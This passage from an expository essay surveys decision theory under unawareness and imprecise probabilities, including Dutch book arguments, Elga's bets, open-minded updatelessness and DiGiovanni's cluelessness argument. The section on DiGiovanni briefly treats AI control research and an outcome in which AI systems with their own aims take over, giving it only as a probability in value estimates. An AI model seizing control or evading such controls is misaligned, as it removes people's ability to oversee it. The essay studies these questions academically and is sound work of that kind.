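| Buy a ticket paying $2 if you do | −$1 | +$2 | $0 |
| Sell the sun ticket back at your new price | none | +$3 | no sale |
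| Total | −$6 | +$5 | +$5 |

You lose $1 either way. Nobody has to mention mist, so this argument avoids the problem that stopped the earlier one.

But the argument depends on some strong assumptions. You must have definite probabilities for your own future probabilities, which few people do. You must also be sure that nothing except greater awareness will change your mind. Steele and Stefánsson exclude changes caused by mind-altering drugs, for instance, or by an arts festival that transforms your whole outlook. You must already have a catch-all for the discovery to split, so the argument doesn't apply to someone who gave "red or blue" a probability of 1. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept that a related principle about the value of outcomes "may rarely be applicable".

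Other philosophers doubt the argument this one is modelled on, a Dutch book argument for deferring to your future beliefs. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that people who don't defer seem to face a sure loss only because philosophers have considered too narrow a range of gambling situations. *Dutch books coherence and logical consistency* treats this Dutch book as an unwelcome result and offers an interpretation of Dutch book arguments on which it fails.

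Even if the argument works, it doesn't support keeping the old ratios. You might think it equally likely that the discovery will leave you with 0.2 for sun and 0.6 for cloud, and that it will leave you with 0.6 for sun and 0.2 for cloud. The probabilities of sun and cloud each average 0.4, so you satisfy Awareness Reflection, yet you are certain that one will end up three times as probable as the other. Steele and Stefánsson see this as another reason to doubt reverse Bayesianism.

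They also assume precise probabilities. If we extend their principle to sets, someone who knows that a discovery will shrink their range for red from between 0.4 and 0.6 to exactly 0.5 should presumably shrink it now. But someone who expects the range to shrink and can't say to what has no such reason to shrink it now. So accepting Grant and colleagues' view that discoveries narrow ranges doesn't commit people to narrowing their own in advance.

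Steele and Stefánsson defend a similar principle for preferences. Suppose you want to go to the beach but predict you will prefer to stay at home once you have thought of the kind of weather you have overlooked. You should then be willing to pay someone to stop you from staying at home. They think this is irrational because you would be paying to act on less information. But committing yourself in advance can be worthwhile when someone else is predicting what you will do.

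### Chicken with a predictor

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies a person who has committed to a plan and then discovers a possibility that would have changed it. Someone is "updateless" if they follow the plan that was best at the outset, even when later news makes another action look better. Macé, Clifton and Kollin wrote the paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, because they worry that AI systems might rush to commit before their rivals do, without first thinking of everything that matters.

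In their version of the game of Chicken, a predictor either dares or swerves. Alice sees its move, then dares or swerves too. The predictor knows in advance how she would respond to each move and chooses its best reply to her plan. If both dare, they crash and Alice gets −10. If only the predictor dares, she gets −1, and if only she dares, she gets 0. Alice therefore plans to dare whatever the predictor does, so that it will swerve.

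Then the predictor dares, and Alice thinks for the first time that some predictors may be crazy and dare regardless. Let p be the probability she now thinks she should have given this possibility at the start.

| If the predictor dares, Alice | Ordinary predictor | Crazy predictor | Average when p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dares | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An ordinary predictor foresees that Alice would dare, so he swerves and she gets 0 in the top row. She gets −10p on average if she dares and −1 if she swerves, so swerving is better when p is above 1/10.

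Macé and colleagues define two ways of being open-minded about such discoveries:

- **Ex-ante optimal:** after each discovery, Alice works out the prior she should have had at the start, given everything she is now aware of. She then follows the plan that was best under that prior, among those compatible with what she has already done.
- **Unexploitable:** Alice does the same, unless it would make her exploitable. In that case she keeps to a plan that was acceptable before the discovery.

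She is exploitable if some opponent does best by making her aware of something and, judged by her new beliefs, her new best plan does worse against that opponent than her old best plan would have. When p is above 1/10, ex-ante optimality requires her to swerve. An ordinary predictor can foresee that if he dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he dares and she gets −1 instead of 0. To be unexploitable she must dare, but that is not optimal because she risks a crash. No plan is therefore both optimal and unexploitable. If p is below 1/10, daring is both.

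Alice could also be closed-minded and ignore every discovery. Nobody could then exploit her by telling her things, but she would crash into every crazy predictor. Her plan might even become impossible to follow, for example if she discovered a rule that forbids it.

Macé and colleagues prefer ex-ante optimality, and this seems right. Alice's loss is not a Dutch book, because she gives up 1 against ordinary predictors to avoid losing 10 against crazy ones. If she had thought of crazy predictors before the game and given them the same probability, she would have made the same choice, and ordinary predictors would still have dared.

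The proposal doesn't select a rule for revising beliefs either, because Macé and colleagues treat the method for setting priors as an input. If Alice has a set of priors and follows maxmin, she swerves whenever the highest value of p in her set is above 1/10, so a range from 0.01 to 0.2 is enough to make her swerve. A wider range therefore makes it easier for an ordinary predictor to make her back down.

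### A sure gain missed

The best-known exploitation argument against sets of priors involves no discovery. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers two bets that a person knows someone will offer one after the other. With red in place of his unspecified event, they are:

- **Bet A:** lose $10 if the ball is red, and win $15 otherwise.
- **Bet B:** win $15 if the ball is red, and lose $10 otherwise.

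Bet A loses $10 if red comes up and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if red comes up and loses $10 otherwise. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. A person with a single prior who judges each bet separately never refuses both, because they refuse A only if the probability of red is at least 0.6 and B only if it is at most 0.4. But suppose the probability of red runs from 0.1 to 0.8. A maxmin chooser, who judges a bet by its lowest average value across the priors, values A at −$5 and B at −$7.50, and so refuses both when judging each separately. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities.

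He considers the reply that someone who refuses A should plan to accept B. He objects that a person who cares only about money faces the same payoffs from B whether or not they were offered A earlier, so a past refusal can't change what is rational now.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, shows that maxmin choosers who look ahead will accept both bets. They foresee that if they refuse A, they will also refuse B and end up with nothing. If they accept A, they will also accept B, because a sure $5 is better than holding A alone, which could be worth −$5 on average. Chandler proves that this works for any range of probabilities, provided that the person is certain, among other things, that they will choose rationally later and won't change their mind about red. Levi's test and rules like Bewley's still permit refusing both bets.

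In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepts that maxmin escapes his argument, but adds that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, a problem that also arose with Ellsberg's urn. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) agrees that a suitable rule handles Elga's two bets, but constructs a more elaborate series of bets that is harder to escape.

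### A discovery between the bets

Elga's argument requires the person's opinion about red to stay the same from one bet to the next, and a discovery between the bets can change it. Suppose a person with a single prior gives red a probability of 0.7. They refuse A and plan to take B, because B alone is worth $7.50 on average and the pair only $5. Then they read the catalogue and decide that half the balls are probably green. If they keep the old proportions among the other balls, the probability of red falls to 0.35 and B is worth −$1.25, so they refuse it too. They have missed a sure gain of $5, because the two bets together would have paid $5 even if the ball were green.

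This person made the best choice available at each point, given their beliefs at the time. They can cite the discovery to excuse their choices, but so can someone with a set of priors, so Elga's bets no longer distinguish people with precise beliefs from people with imprecise ones.

But people with sets of priors may need the excuse more often. Suppose a maxmin chooser gives red a probability between 0.65 and 0.8, and therefore also refuses A and plans to take B. After the catalogue, they give green a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. If they combine every old prior with every probability of green in that range, the probability of red could be as low as 0.325, so they refuse B. A person with one prior who gave red 0.7 and then green 0.3 would still take B, which would be worth $2.25.

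Sometimes the discovery shows that the gain was never sure. Suppose A wins $15 on blue, B wins $15 on red, and each loses $10 on any other colour. If blue and red are the only colours listed, these are the same bets as before. But if the ball is green, anyone who took both loses $20. Learning that green is possible therefore gives someone who refused A a good reason to abandon a plan to take B. The version of planning that Elga discusses allows this, because it requires people to follow through only "if nothing unforeseen happens".

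The maxmin chooser who looked ahead and accepted A is worse off. Suppose they first put the probability of red between 0.1 and 0.8 and, after reading the catalogue, put the probability of green between 0.1 and 0.3. The worst-case expected value is now −$6.50 for A alone and −$2.50 for both bets, so they still take B, this time to reduce the possible loss. A person with a single prior of 0.5 for red would also have accepted A.

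## How wide should the set be while possibilities are still missing?

We have to make most decisions before we have discovered every possibility. Suppose you give red 0.4, blue 0.4 and "another colour" 0.2, and someone offers you a free ticket that pays $10 on red, nothing on blue and an unknown amount, which could be negative, on any other colour. If the unknown amount is x dollars, the ticket is worth 4 + 0.2x on average, so it is worth taking as long as x can't be below −$20, whatever colours you have missed. But if x could be anything from −$1,000 to $1,000, the ticket's average value could be anything from −$196 to $204, and the $4 expected from red makes little difference.

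In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues in effect that people who want to do good impartially always hold the second kind of ticket. They care about every consequence, however distant, and they can describe most of the consequences that matter only roughly or not at all.

### Valuing outcomes you can only describe roughly

DiGiovanni's method for valuing such acts, called unawareness-inclusive expected value, has four steps:

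1. List the hypotheses you can describe, and add a catch-all for everything else.
2. Split each of these into more detailed versions, which stand in for the possible worlds it covers.
3. Give each detailed version w a precise value v(w), and hold a set P of probability distributions over the versions, conditional on each act.
4. Calculate the act's expected value under every distribution in P.

For an act a, the result is a set of numbers:

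UEV(a) = { Σ p(w | a) · v(w) : p in P }.

One act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every prior p in the set P, as in Bewley's unanimity rule. DiGiovanni rejects shortcuts that reduce the set to a single number, because the set's boundaries are too vague to justify such a number.

The worked example concerns research on AI control, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems even if they have bad aims. DiGiovanni considers whose values might get locked in as civilisation spreads through space, and estimates how the research would change the probability of each outcome. These are two of the estimates:

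| Long-run outcome | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with their own aims take over | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans prevail | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans prevail | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The research makes a takeover less likely in both columns, but whether its overall effect is positive or negative depends on the value of a future run by benevolent humans. In a second pair of estimates, the values stay fixed, but the research lowers the risk of a takeover in the first estimate and raises it in the second, and the total goes from +0.0005 to −0.0045. In a third pair, the research lowers the risk of a takeover by the same amount both times. Only the split of that probability between benevolent humans and "anything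 else" changes, and the total goes from +0.0010 to −0.0003.

DiGiovanni calls the ranges behind these numbers wild guesses, and some are easier to reject than others. The negative total in the table requires an AI takeover to be worth 3.5 times as much as a future run by benevolent humans, which many people would rule out. The third pair is harder to reject because it requires only that some other outcome, such as a catastrophe that the research makes more likely, could be worse than a takeover.

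Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, don't think any plausible amount of imprecision undermines the case for reducing risks from AI. DiGiovanni gives two reasons for keeping the set wide anyway. First, the considerations people have thought of may be a biased sample, since people tend to notice hypotheses that interest them or that their friends discuss. So when a new pessimistic consideration turns up, it is unclear how much more pessimistic to become about the ones still missing. Second, even if the list of categories is complete, each category is so coarse that it needs its own catch-all.

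### Justification without unanimity

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three premises and invites people to attack them:

- To justify preferring an act on impartial grounds, you need some reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
- If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no such reason.
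- Your understanding is in fact that coarse, for any two acts.

DiGiovanni thinks values such as honesty and compassion can still guide a person when impartial concern for consequences doesn't settle what to do, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

The Effective Altruism Forum then held a competition for critiques, which drew 76 essays. The judges, Jesse Clifton, Andreas Mogensen and DiGiovanni, withheld the largest prize because no essay had significantly changed their minds (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The winning essay, by Elliott Thornley, shows that unanimity itself ranks more acts than DiGiovanni allows.

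In the earlier example, the options were 1 unit in the first of two states, 1 unit in the second, and a certain 0.4, and the first state had a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Unanimity can't rank any two of these options. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two gives an expected payoff of 0.5 under every prior, which is more than 0.4. The coin toss is therefore justified over the sure payoff, so some acts are better than others.

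Under standard assumptions, if an act isn't best under any prior in the set, some mixture of acts beats it. Thornley therefore proposes discarding such acts where you can identify them, and choosing one that is uniquely best under some prior. You could find a candidate by asking which act is best under the probabilities you would state if forced to.

Clifton replies that being best under one prior is very weak support for an act. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best under one distribution and terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton would not let such weak support override other moral considerations. He also doubts that people can tell which acts pass the test, or that they must prefer to randomise. Thornley's argument does refute the claim that no two acts are ever comparable, but it leaves unranked the first two options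 in the example, which are the ones people argue about.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that a single prior that ranks two acts differently from the rest can turn a clear preference into no preference. He explores measures of how strongly the set supports one act over another, such as the gap between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges divided by the sum of their half-widths. Compared with doing nothing, which is worth 0, an act worth between −1 and 9 scores 4/5 = 0.8, while an act worth between −8 and 10 scores only 1/9. Both acts are incomparable with doing nothing under unanimity, but the first seems much easier to defend.

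This score is appealing, but it depends on the ends of the range, which Clifton thinks are so fuzzy for distant consequences that even the degree of preference may be indeterminate. He also objects that the measure violates independence. If both acts share an extra uncertain benefit between −10 and 10, the first score falls from 0.8 to 4/25 = 0.16, although the benefit is the same whichever act you choose. Clifton would instead use the midpoint of the difference between the acts. The shared benefit then cancels out, but the resulting preferences can be circular.

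Another second-place essay defends bracketing, or basing a decision only on the consequences you aren't clueless about. In its version, you ask whether each affected person has reason to prefer one act, and ignore the people for whom you can't tell. DiGiovanni found this more plausible after reading the essay but doubts it will settle much. A donation to prevent malaria may be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so you still have the original problem of weighing their interests against each other.

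### Acting on a best guess

Other critics would avoid the wide set altogether. Lewis and Shulman, whom DiGiovanni answers, argue that people make better decisions when they commit to precise probabilities. Lewis adds that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions. If guesses about the far future are even slightly better than chance, a person always has some reason to follow them.

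DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence that such guesses about total consequences tend to be right. The record of short-range forecasting counts in their favour, biases in which hypotheses people think of count against them, and it is unclear how to weigh the two. As for better decisions, DiGiovanni argues that measuring a method's average performance already requires a precise distribution over decision problems. In *The Learning Trap*, dan.pandori (2026) tries to get past what he calls an exchange of intuitions by simulating agents that act on best guesses and agents that respect incomparability. But the same objection applies, because whoever writes a simulation must choose its decision problems.

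MacAskill and Soares suggest a simpler way to reach a best guess: assume that the good and bad effects you haven't thought of cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of these effects doesn't make them symmetric, and that discovering one bad effect should change your view of the rest, so they no longer cancel out. Robi Rahman objects in the comments that this helps, since you could update in the direction the discovery suggests. DiGiovanni answers that discoveries give reasons to update in several directions at once, and that having no clear overall update is different from having no update.

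The best objection to DiGiovanni here may be Ngo's point that everyday decisions also involve rough models and missing possibilities. DiGiovanni accepts this but says the gaps matter only when the ranking of options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill them. In the opening example, the ticket is worth taking as long as x can't fall below −$20. This test is clear, but applying it requires a lower limit on x, and setting that limit is a judgment about things you haven't thought of. Someone willing to make that judgment for an ordinary purchase can't reject all such judgments in principle, but they can still say that the evidence for a limit is much weaker when the effects may last for millions of years.

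### Arguments you haven't worked out yet

West (2026) tries to supply such a limit in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*. He treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time, because people often have all the relevant facts but haven't put them together. For example, you may know that people who give up beef eat more small animals, and that small animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie, without noticing that a campaign against beef could increase animal suffering.

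Let v be your current estimate of how much better one act is than another, and V* the estimate you would reach after unlimited reflection. West assumes that you can't predict which way further reflection will move you, much like Steele and Stefánsson's Awareness Reflection. Let R be the total squared movement you still expect. R is then also the variance of V* around v, and a standard result called Cantelli's inequality gives

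P(V* has the opposite sign to v) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R).

If v is 3 and R is 1, the chance that reflection would reverse your ranking is at most 10%. For that limit to fall below 5%, v has to be more than about 4.4 times the square root of R.

West estimates R from how much the estimate has moved so far, assuming that people usually think of the considerations that seem most important to them first. The chess program Stockfish uses a related rule. In West's example, it was due to stop after 16 rounds of search, but its preferred move changed in the 16th round and changed back in the 18th. It stopped after the 20th, once its preferred move had stayed the same for three rounds.

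One commenter objected that chess programs can rely on their rules of thumb because they have been tuned on a huge number of games, while nobody has comparable experience of the far future. West replied that the inequality holds for any distribution, but conceded that the estimate of R does not. DiGiovanni's point about biased samples applies to R, because people can learn little about future revisions from past ones if they have been looking in the wrong places. The concession is large because the bound on a reversal depends heavily on R. If v is 3 and R could be anything from 1 to 25, the bound ranges from 10% to about 74%.

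West's model is also better suited to discoveries you could make by reflection than to those that require new information. You could have thought of the surprise party if you had reflected longer, but you couldn't learn what is in the maker's catalogue just by thinking about red and blue balls. West accepts that the bound concerns only what you would conclude from the information you have, and that this conclusion could be quite wrong.

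### Doubting the whole set

So far, the only way to represent doubt about a set of priors has been to add more priors, but recent economic theory offers an alternative. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a person is unsure which model in a set is correct but assumes that one of them is, from misspecification, where the truth may lie outside the set.

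Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give a rule for someone worried about both, such as a policy-maker with several climate models who suspects that all of them are wrong. Let Q be the set of models that the person can defend on substantive grounds. The value of an act f is

V(f) = min over p of [ Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) + min over q in Q of c(p, q) ],

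where p can be any probability measure on the state space, and c(p, q) is a penalty that is 0 when p equals q and positive otherwise. The person considers every measure, including those nobody can defend, but a measure far from all the models in Q carries a large penalty and so has less influence. If every measure outside Q carries an infinite penalty, the rule reduces to maxmin over Q.

A common penalty is λ times the relative entropy, Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)), where a lower λ means more fear of misspecification. For a single model q, the value is then −λ ln Σ q(s) exp(−u(f(s))/λ). The table applies this to tickets that pay 1 unit of utility. In the first two columns of values, the models give red a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and blue the rest. In the last column, they all give "another colour" a probability of 0.1.

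| λ | Ticket on red | Ticket on "red or blue" | Same ticket, if the models include another colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (maxmin) | 0.40 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.23 |

When λ is 1, the measure that determines the value of the ticket on red gives red a probability of about 0.20, well below the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Adding its penalty of about 0.09 gives the ticket a value of 0.29. Widening the range to start at 0.29 would give the same value, but not if the stakes were higher. A ticket that pays 10 units is worth 2.9 under the wider set but only 0.51 under the penalty rule, because the penalty on each measure stays the same while the possible loss grows. For this reason, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues have to weaken Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence axiom, which would rule out any concern about misspecification.

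In the middle column, the ticket on "red or blue" is worth 1 however low λ is, because relative entropy puts an infinite penalty on any measure that gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under the model. This is a serious limitation when possibilities may be missing, since a person using this rule can doubt the proportions of red and blue but can't allow for green. Other penalties can avoid this, but only if the state space includes green or a catch-all, so allowing for misspecification doesn't remove the need for a catch-all.

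The theory does connect the two sides of the dispute about DiGiovanni's argument. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues follow Gilboa and colleagues in pairing a unanimity ranking with a cautious complete ranking. They also adjust the unanimity ranking for misspecification, and the formula above gives their complete ranking. DiGiovanni could accept the complete ranking as a way to reach a decision but deny that it gives an impartial reason for the choice.

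### Leaving room for later revision

How wide the set should be now also depends on how you expect to revise it. Suppose again that your range for red, 0.4 to 0.6, rests on the maker's assurance, and you suspect that a discovery may undermine it and widen the range to between 0.2 and 0.8. Under reverse full-Bayesianism, you can't add new ratios after a discovery, so your set has to include the wider range from the start. If you choose by maxmin, you then value a ticket on red at 0.2. The averaging rule of Grant and colleagues has the same effect. If you allow yourself to reopen the set when a discovery undermines your reasons for it, you can keep the narrower range for now and value the ticket at 0.4. You would therefore sell the ticket for a sure 0.3 in the first case but keep it in the second.

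How wide the set should be also depends on the rule for updating on ordinary evidence. Under the generalised Bayes rule, a set that includes extreme priors may never narrow, which is a reason to leave them out at the beginning. Someone who follows Kovach's threshold rule can start with a wider set.

Fear of misspecification can change in a similar way. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, models an agent whose fear fades when a model explains past observations well. The agent's long-run behaviour can match expected utility, maxmin or the penalty rule with a single model, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes the agent dissatisfied. Such an agent can begin with a few defensible models and a low λ, then become less cautious if those models explain the observations well.

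All of this requires feedback, though. Draws from an urn can show that a range was too wide, but nobody will observe the effects of today's choices on the distant future in time to learn from them. DiGiovanni doubts that even putting off the decision to think more is clearly better than deciding now. Suppose thinking would lead you to an act that beats doing nothing by 1 under every distribution. Without thinking, you would choose an act that beats doing nothing by 5 under some distributions and loses to it by 5 under others. Under unanimity, only the first act is better than doing nothing, but it still doesn't rank above the second, because the second does better under some distributions.

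Feedback also comes too late if you can't reverse the choice. A person who can sell the ticket on red next week can start with the range from 0.4 to 0.6 and see whether the maker's assurance proves correct. Someone who has to stake their savings on red today can't benefit from revising the set later, so they have a stronger reason to include the possibility of 20% red now.
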